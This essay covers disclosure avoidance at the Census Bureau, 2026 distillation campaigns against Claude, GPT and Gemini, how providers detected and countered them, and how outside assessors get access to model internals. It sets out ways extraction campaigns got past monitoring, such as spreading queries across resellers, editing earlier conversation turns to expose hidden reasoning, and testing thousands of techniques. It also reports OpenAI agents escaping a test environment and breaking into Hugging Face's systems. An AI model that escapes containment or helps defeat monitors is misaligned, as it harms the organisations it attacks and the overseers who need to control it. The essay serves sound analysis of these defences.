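No theorem determines the right value of ε, and the Bureau no longer gets to choose one. *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order from its parent, the Department of Commerce, took effect on June 4 and bans adding noise to any statistics the Bureau publishes. The Bureau must instead prefer "coarsening", which means rounding figures, merging categories or giving ranges, and may withhold figures only as a last resort.

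The order states that the department's primary aim is accurate and objective information. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says that noise had raised concerns about less accurate and less trustworthy statistics. It says the ban also covers swapping and artificial records, but not products already published, such as the 2020 Census. It acknowledges that the permitted methods can reduce the amount and detail of data, especially for small areas and groups.

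In *An American privacy emergency*, a joint statement, Dwork (2026) and six colleagues, including Abowd and Cohen, argue that the order will make statistics less useful, less protective of privacy, or both. They also say that political interests drove the order, and as evidence they quote a policy group's complaint that differential privacy would make it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship status.

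Their main technical argument is that several coarsened totals can still reveal exact figures. In their example, a county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. An agency that wants to hide each company's workforce publishes only totals for pairs of companies. With invented numbers, these might be:

| Published total | Employees |
|---|---|
| Both companies in North Bend | 42 |
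| Both companies in South Bend | 28 |
| Both breweries | 50 |
| The two publicly owned companies (North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler) | 38 |

The last two totals add up to 88, which includes North Bend's brewery twice and each South Bend company once. Subtracting South Bend's total of 28 leaves 60, so North Bend's brewery has 30 employees. The other three figures then follow, even though every published total covers two companies. Noise in the totals would prevent an exact solution.

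Coarser categories could also prevent it, but the published data would lose detail. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, say the order moves the Bureau closer to its standards for the 1980 Census, which relied on withholding figures. When Abowd and colleagues applied the 1980 rules to modern redistricting data, they found that the Bureau would have to withhold up to 87.7% of the block-level tables. Even then, the rules would not provably protect unique individuals, because people could work out some withheld figures by subtraction from the published ones.

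The Bureau has not yet settled on methods for the 2030 Census. It plans to release trial data in mid-2027 for public comment, which would let outside researchers attempt a reconstruction before it publishes the real results.

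## Extraction campaigns reported by AI companies and governments

During 2026, AI companies and US government agencies described large campaigns to copy language models by querying them through the companies' ordinary services. The companies call this practice distillation. The secrets at stake are the model's capabilities and the hidden reasoning that helps another model acquire them. The campaigns collected text, not activations or weights, and none of the reports concerns interpretability queries. However, the reports are the main real-world evidence that answers that look harmless individually can together cause a serious loss.

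### Anthropic's two counts

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). One typical prompt, which an honest customer could easily send too, asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. Anthropic treats such a prompt as part of a campaign when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. At about the same time, Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

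By September, Anthropic was reporting much larger numbers. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five. The figures below are minimums.

| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
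| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no total given |

Anthropic attributed 80 times as many queries to DeepSeek for two weeks in July as it did in the February report. DeepSeek may have sent far more queries, or Anthropic may have become better at finding them, in which case the February count was much too low. The number of queries from each company is also uncertain because several companies buy access from the same resellers. Some accounts that Anthropic assigned to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

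The September report also describes exchanges that began as queries written for ordinary purposes. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers to them, and kept exchanges for training. SenseTime, another of the seven, bought transcripts that intermediaries had recorded from people using Claude. In both cases, the answers became training material only because of how they were used afterwards, so an auditor could not have discovered this by examining the queries or answers.

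### The campaign for OpenAI's hidden reasoning

OpenAI's models show users a summary of their reasoning but hide the full version. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes an attempt to collect the full version. The people behind it got the models to reproduce protected reasoning in a form the user could read, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its stored conversations. Encrypting the reasoning was not enough, because a model that can use the reasoning may also repeat it.

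The distillation attack on OpenAI began at a low level on July 1, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026). On July 24 and 25, OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fit the same extraction pattern, an average of only four prompts per user. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI says it stopped the operation. It banned accounts, tightened its sign-up controls, expanded its network monitoring and fixed the flaw, which it says other companies' models share.

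OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the activity, but said it was unclear whether all of it was related. Johnson points out that OpenAI offered no technical evidence for blaming Moonshot and refused to give more details "for security reasons". Johnson's outlet, CyberScoop, asked Moonshot for comment, but the article contains no reply.

Experiments by OpenAI and Anthropic suggest why a thief would want a model's full reasoning. OpenAI trained copies of one base model on either exact reasoning or summaries with final answers. The copies trained on exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). Another Chinese report, 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, describes Anthropic's comparison on a benchmark of programming tasks. A model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4%, and one trained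 on summarised reasoning scored 71.8%. Hiding the reasoning therefore made the copy worse, but the copy trained on summaries still performed well on the programming tasks. The scores do not show how much either model learned from Claude, since both may have been good at programming before the training.

### The government advisory

In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They wrote that six companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. All but StepFun also appear in Anthropic's reports. The agencies argue that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy.

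The advisory recommends that AI companies look for suspicious accounts and prompts, compare findings with other providers, and subtly change their answers to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. The last measure may not work for long because, according to the advisory, distillers check the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures. An honest user suspected by mistake would receive worse answers without knowing it.

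The advisory contains at least one error, in either its dates or its list of models. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the American models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, and R1 had already come out that January. The error makes the advisory weaker support for the details of the accusation, though it doesn't refute the accusation in general. The agencies may also have relied partly on the AI companies' own data, so their agreement with the companies is not necessarily independent confirmation.

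### How strong the accusations are

Only the providers hold the logs, so outsiders cannot check the distillation reports as researchers checked the parameter-recovery experiments. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) carefully described the February accusation as involving 16 million interactions that Anthropic "judged to be distillation attempts". She also noted that the offence the companies identified was a breach of contract, because it violated their terms of service.

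The companies have an interest in how governments respond. Anthropic argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, and 新智元 reports that OpenAI has asked Congress for tighter export controls. But distillers are also paying customers, and according to 许, Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away their traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens. Anthropic would have little reason to do that if it did not believe its own findings.

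Some of the disagreement is about whether the practice is unusual. *The distillation panic*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, calls distillation an industry-standard technique and the use of closed APIs for it a long-standing grey area. Its example is xAI, an American company that distilled OpenAI's models. The article disputes the label "attack" more than the evidence that extraction happened. A provider that wants to keep a capability secret suffers the same loss whether or not competitors consider the method normal.

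The accused companies' gains are less clear. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train three versions of its Qwen model, but nobody has published a comparison with a Qwen model trained without that data. The reports therefore lack a control group, as the Census Bureau's early results did.

### Signals the providers used

In its February report, Anthropic relied heavily on links between accounts, which it found through network addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. It matched some metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's public product plans. Other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. The government advisory also suggests looking for heavy use, such as new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, or subscriptions with as much traffic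 as a whole company.

Providers also examine the content of queries. Anthropic looked for repetitive prompts concentrated on the skills most valuable for training. OpenAI uses machine learning and human reviewers to find users who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*. Each of these activities can be innocent; for example, a company choosing between two chatbots will score their responses.

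The companies could link accounts using payment and network details, but Khilar's monitor could not, so their successes are not evidence that a monitor can find a campaign from queries alone. The real campaigns also differed from Khilar's simulated ones, and from each other, in how heavily they used each account. The averages below for real campaigns are calculated from Anthropic's rounded figures.

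| Campaign | Accounts | Queries per account per week |
|---|---|---|
| Khilar's simulation | 50 | 33 |
| Moonshot, forwarding customers' requests | 5,380 | 39 |
| Xiaomi | 1,500 | 93 |
| Alibaba, at its peak daily rate | 3,500 | 6,000 |

Alibaba's accounts sent 6,000 queries a week, which might have attracted attention by volume alone. Moonshot's accounts were about as active as Khilar's simulated ones, and they carried requests written by real customers. Khilar's results suggest that a monitor looking for unusual topics would probably have missed Moonshot's accounts. Anthropic still found them, and it says it identifies reseller accounts through metadata and signs of irregular activity.

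OpenAI's case should have been even harder for such a monitor, with four prompts per user and a very small share of colluders. In a service with only 10 million users, 15,000 colluders would be 0.15%, and Khilar found no usable detector at shares of 2.5% or below. But unlike ordinary prompts, these were trying to obtain protected reasoning, and a provider can check each request for that. The check would not help against someone who asks ordinary questions and keeps the answers.

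Bans can reveal further links between accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. But in Khilar's simulation, many honest teams also moved their work when their accounts were slowed down, so banning accounts by association risks banning honest teams. 新智元 reports that OpenAI bans whole networks at once, from thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. One reseller network in Anthropic's February report had more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, so banning the whole network would also cut off those customers.

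### A 90 to 99% fall

In October, Anthropic reported early evidence that new defences had reduced the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99% (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). It measured "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", as quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), so the figure covers hidden reasoning, which is only part of what a distiller can learn from.

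许 describes three layers of defence. The first restricts access to the reasoning. For example, new API accounts can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation, which distillers had done to get at the reasoning that followed. The second uses a two-stage classifier to find and block extraction attempts. Accounts that keep trying face stricter usage limits and must pay for the blocked requests. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack.

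The classifier wrongly flags less than 0.1% of requests, which could still mean up to 100,000 false alarms in 100 million honest requests. It could also miss many attacks despite this low false-alarm rate. Anthropic can measure only what identified distillers collect, and successful defences may push others into channels it does not see. For example, if distillers used to collect 100 million exchanges a month, all visible to the provider, and the provider now sees 5 million, it would report a 95% fall. If distillers collect another 20 million through unidentified accounts or purchased transcripts, the real fall is 75%.

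Even an accurate figure would describe the rate of leakage without limiting the total. After a 90% cut, a campaign as large as Alibaba's would still get the equivalent of 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as Anthropic's entire February count. After a 99% cut, it would get 1.5 million, which may still be plenty. Anthropic says its own research produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, and one of Khilar's small models improved markedly after only 100. A distiller could also continue longer or open more accounts. A leakage budget would count everything since the first query, including the data that distillers already had when the defences were introduced.

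In November, OpenAI reported a different measure in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. In its internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). If those rates applied to the 16,000 prompts that OpenAI saw over two days in July, successes would drop from 8,640 to 32.

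That calculation assumes that attackers keep using methods that mostly fail. In one case in Anthropic's September report, a company sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique. Nearly all failed, and the company then built a larger campaign on the few that worked. An average success rate of 0.2% could mean that every technique works once in 500 tries, or that one technique in 500 works every time. In the second case, a distiller who found the working technique could use it until the provider noticed.

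## How outside researchers are given access to model internals

A provider can choose which outside researchers study its model's internals and set terms before they start, whereas a provider fighting distillation usually doesn't know who is sending the queries. Statistical agencies have long done this with their most sensitive records, letting a small number of approved analysts see nearly everything and then checking what the analysts take away.

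### Secure rooms and output checking

Many data holders plan such access around the Five Safes, a framework that Felix Ritchie devised at Britain's Office for National Statistics around 2006. According to the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control for Outputs* (Griffiths, Greci and colleagues, 2019), the data holder asks whether the analysts have the right credentials and motives (safe people), whether the work is proper research (safe projects), how much the data reveal about individuals (safe data), whether the place of work has enough safeguards (safe settings), and whether the results could identify anyone (safe outputs).

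A safe setting may be a locked room or a remote desktop that the data holder controls. It typically blocks internet access and gives analysts no way to copy files out. Analysts can look at individual records and run as many analyses as they like, and staff called output checkers review the results before releasing them. The data holder doesn't have to judge each query, but must trust the analysts with what they see and remember.

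Output checkers often start with a minimum group size. In an example from Griffiths and colleagues, two companies in a sector have a combined turnover of £1,000,000. If one has a turnover of £400,000, it can work out that the other's is £600,000. It could not do this if the total included a third company. Three is therefore the lowest sensible threshold, and many secure settings use a higher one in case someone combines the result with other information.

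A higher threshold doesn't prevent differencing, the kind of subtraction that revealed the female professor's salary. The two totals may come from different projects and be published a year apart. Neither team would have done anything wrong, and a checker who saw only the second request would have no reason to refuse it.

To catch this, checkers need a record of everything the setting has released, for all projects. Nancy Burns of National Records of Scotland introduced Graeme Diack to tracking such differences in a spreadsheet, and Diack developed the idea into a package for the statistical language R. The work grows quickly. After 1,000 releases, checking a new table against each earlier one takes 1,000 comparisons, but checking it against every pair of earlier tables takes 499,500. Audit Expert's matrix would cover all the combinations at once, but it would only work for exact sums, and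 analysts also take away regressions, graphs and maps.

Output checking therefore relies heavily on judgement. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) contrasts rules that allow no exceptions with a "principles-based" approach, in which trained checkers and researchers work from guidelines. A researcher who wants an exception must show that the result discloses nothing sensitive, that it is important, and that the case is unusual. Software can make checking faster and more consistent by applying the routine checks and keeping a structured record, but this doesn't prove a limit on total leakage.

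The SACRO guide to output checking sorts results into classes and gives a rule or rule of thumb for each. An access provider could do the same for interpretability results. The effect of a single patch might pass with little review, while raw activations, gradients and steering vectors would need much more.

Some of the results would be trained models, such as probes and sparse autoencoders. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) found that secure research environments had no mature processes or tools for checking AI models, and relied on manual checks that were probably inadequate. A checker can read a table of counts, but can't look at a probe's 8,192 numbers and tell what they reveal.

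A secure room would still greatly reduce how much a researcher could take away. A 50-page report contains about 150 KB of text, as much data as nine activation vectors from the hypothetical 70-billion-weight model. Even if the researcher recorded activations at every layer for thousands of prompts inside the room, the report could hold only a tiny fraction of the weights. But the researcher could easily take out the model's width, a password or an unpublished training method, either in the report or by memorizing it.

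### Research through a remote interface

In 2023, Bucknall and Trager proposed a research interface that would let researchers work remotely. Researchers would send experiments to the provider, which would run them and return only what the research needs. The provider would still need a separate rule for the total leakage across experiments.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service based at Northeastern University, runs experiments remotely on open models. A researcher writes a short program that specifies which activations to read or change. NDIF runs it on a large model that several researchers share and returns the values the program saved. NDIF shows that remote interpretability is practical, but it has not needed to solve the leakage problem because anyone can download the models' weights. Its users' queries would still be good data for measuring leakage.

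In October 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab opened Tinker, an interface for training open models. The user's program sends examples and triggers each model update, while the company's servers calculate the gradients and adjust a small set of added weights. At launch, its main commands let users train and save models and generate text, but not read activations.

An interface like Tinker could offer activation hooks, code that runs at a chosen point inside the model to read or change its activations. People discussing Tinker have pointed out that added hooks can interact and break security properties. Suppose the provider of a closed model returns a layer's output only as an average over at least ten tokens. One hook reads this average, and another performs ordinary ablation by setting the output to zero at chosen tokens. Neither hook reveals any token's vector by itself, but a researcher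 who sets nine of ten vectors to zero can multiply the average by ten to get the remaining one.

A provider could fix this case by calculating the average before any ablation, or by refusing to combine the two hooks. But with 20 kinds of hook, it would have to check 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Hooks can also interact across runs, because a researcher can subtract one run's average from another's. Approving hooks individually is therefore no safer than approving database queries individually.

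### Assessors inside OpenAI

In 2026, AI companies began bringing outside assessors into their offices. Earlier outside testing often covered only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The problem had arisen much earlier in development.

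Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on September 12 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Later that month, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, which include giving the company time to fix problems before assessors make them public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

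On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their first projects differ considerably:

| Assessor | Subject | Announced arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Interpretability researchers using Goodfire's own platform |
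| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Samples from saved versions of the model, training transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December, with access to raw reasoning |

Goodfire's project comes closest to a series of interpretability queries on a closed model. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire also plans to publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks the project looks a lot like contract work. If so, it shows that OpenAI will let outsiders examine a model's internals, but not how OpenAI would treat an independent group whose findings it might dislike.

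Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed list of terms. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, supplies devices and computing on its premises, and may screen people for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, can use some of its own tools, and can ask for more access. It will publicly report which requests OpenAI approved or declined.

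OpenAI may read the report before publication and ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An unredacted version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some people outside the company's management will see the full evidence.

Apollo's terms are similar. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo says that OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but cannot request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, and a reader might learn something from that, much as a database user can learn from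 a refused query.

This is effectively output checking, and it is also vulnerable to differencing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one assessor reports that monitors flagged 0.2% of the transcripts from a training run, and another reports that they flagged 3,000. Readers can then calculate that the run produced 1.5 million transcripts, which OpenAI may have wanted to keep secret. Four organisations will be publishing about related parts of the company, so their reports could be combined in this way. OpenAI sees the reports before publication, so it could keep a record of what they reveal together.

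None of the terms Transluce lists limits total leakage. OpenAI's protocols have headings for scope, the secure environment, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication, but none for cumulative disclosure. OpenAI may have an internal limit, but unless it publishes that limit, assessors can't predict when they will reach it, and outsiders can't tell whether a refusal was necessary.

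Under its arrangement with Anthropic, METR published an assessment in November of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the findings raised concerns about how close companies are to AI that can build more powerful AI by itself.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier exercise in which AI companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote a public report. This process controls each disclosure but has no stated limit on the total. METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically, so a company would need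 to compare each new report with the earlier ones.

### Less access than promised

Critics mainly object that OpenAI's assessors see too little. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that their access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

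OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and thought its partners were credible and its investigations valuable, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's promise.

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing about what they had agreed. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the access OpenAI had first meant to give, and that talks were continuing. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the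 pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

OpenAI announced that Apollo would get selected models and saved versions, training data, monitoring systems and contact with researchers, though the word "selected" leaves a lot of room for disagreement. Nightingale later argued in a memo that the access was not enough to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to examine. The published accounts don't establish whether concern about leakage led to the narrower access, so the dispute doesn't show how much access a provider could safely give.

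### Audits that need less

A provider has less reason to refuse an auditor who can answer a question with less information. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how access, data and compute affect an audit's success. Access ranges from the model's final output, to its scores, to more and more of its hidden layers. Data is the number of queries, and compute is the size of the neural network the auditor trains for the audit.

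Goyal and colleagues trained an auditing network for many combinations of the three resources, measured its accuracy, and looked for combinations that worked equally well. If 1,000 queries with no internal access gave the same accuracy as 100 queries with access to one hidden layer, for example, a provider and an auditor could choose between them. The measured accuracies are lower limits on what an auditor could achieve, because a better auditing method might do more with the same resources.

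Their three tasks gave different results:

| Task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and compute |
| Detect whether a developer has substituted the model's answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Internal access, especially to early layers |
| Detect lies in a language model's replies | Four models with 24 to 72 billion weights | The first hidden layer the auditor received, with modest gains from queries and compute |

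Giving the lie detector more layers did not always help it recognise kinds of lies it had not seen before, but more compute did. A provider asked for activations from every layer could reasonably ask why the auditor needs them. But it could not justify refusing all internal access by claiming that more queries would work just as well, because they did not for detecting manipulation or lies.

Goyal and colleagues measured how useful each combination was, not how much it leaked, and the two can differ. Suppose an auditor makes 3,000 queries, the most in the lie-detection experiment, and receives one vector of 8,192 numbers for each. The vectors take up 49 MB, or about 0.035% of the hypothetical 140 GB model, so they would barely count toward a cap on data. But the auditor received hidden layers starting from the output end, and the last hidden layer feeds directly into the output weights. If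 the provider also returned full logits, a ledger for the output layer could be more than a third full. This is a calculation rather than a result from the experiment, but researchers could add leakage as a fourth measurement.

A provider can also change the form of its answers. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) designs fairness audits that compare a model's treatment of people in different groups without trying to reconstruct the model or obtain its decision about each person. The work concerns classifiers' outputs, not their internal activations.

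A simplified version shows why comparisons are enough to measure the gap in approval rates between two groups. Suppose a model approves or rejects loans, and the auditor submits 100 random pairs, each with one applicant from group A and one from group B. For each pair, the auditor learns only which applicant the model favoured, if either. If it favoured the A applicant in 30 pairs, the B applicant in 10 and neither in 60, its approval rate is 20 percentage points higher for A than for B. The auditor can't tell whether the model approved or rejected both applicants in each of the 60 equal pairs, so group A's approval rate could be anywhere from 30% to 90%.

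An auditor can still combine comparisons to learn individual decisions. In the simplified version, a comparison that favours one applicant reveals both decisions, because the model must have approved that person and rejected the other. The auditor could then compare an approved applicant from group A with everyone in group B. Each comparison would reveal as much as an ordinary query, because the result would be equal only if the model had also approved the B applicant. Drawing the pairs at random and never reusing an applicant would prevent this, but the provider would have to enforce that rule across all auditors.

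Ajarra and Basu prove that choosing a limited set of comparisons that can identify every candidate model is NP-complete. This makes efficient extraction hard in the worst case, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can make extra queries or faces an easy case. In their experiments, the auditor could estimate unfairness accurately while several different models still fitted all the answers. A provider would want this outcome, and an auditor could check for it in any finished log.

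A provider that knows it is under audit may also give false answers. One version of Ajarra and Basu's method tolerates some false comparisons if the provider corrupts each comparison with a probability below one half. If a provider lies more often than that, the auditor needs another way to check its answers. Goyal and colleagues found that internal access was most valuable for this problem, so an auditor who requests very little access may have to assume that the provider is honest.

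### Secrecy and scrutiny

Providers have good reasons to be cautious about giving internal access. It can expose more than an ordinary API does, and a company can't take a secret back once a competitor has it. Assessors who work with several rival companies could also accidentally pass on what they learned.

But the same rules can prevent outsiders from finding out what went wrong. After the Hugging Face incident, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that they had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

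The ban on queries is hard to justify as protection against copying. If each of the three researchers had typed one question a minute for eight hours a day, they would have sent 8,640 questions in six days, whereas Alibaba's campaign collected 151 million exchanges. The researchers might have discovered something damaging about how the model behaves, but that was the purpose of the investigation, and the facts that investigators look for may be the ones a company wants to keep secret.

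A company that decides case by case what counts as confidential can hide its failures, even if it doesn't mean to. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that unclear rules also discourage employees from helping outsiders. OpenAI had fired all three from its safety and alignment staff. Accounts of the reasons differ, and the letter gives only their side. Even so, an assessor who depends on conversations with employees will learn less if those employees don't know what they may say.

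According to Faisal, OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models and that companies can bring in independent assessors instead. The terms those assessors work under matter more if companies rely on them in place of public oversight. If a provider listed its secrets in advance and published a limit on total leakage, an assessor could predict a refusal from the record of past answers, as with a simulatable auditor. Any refusal that could not be predicted this way would need another explanation. Transluce has promised to publish the requests that OpenAI declines, but without such a list and limit, readers will have to guess why OpenAI declined them.
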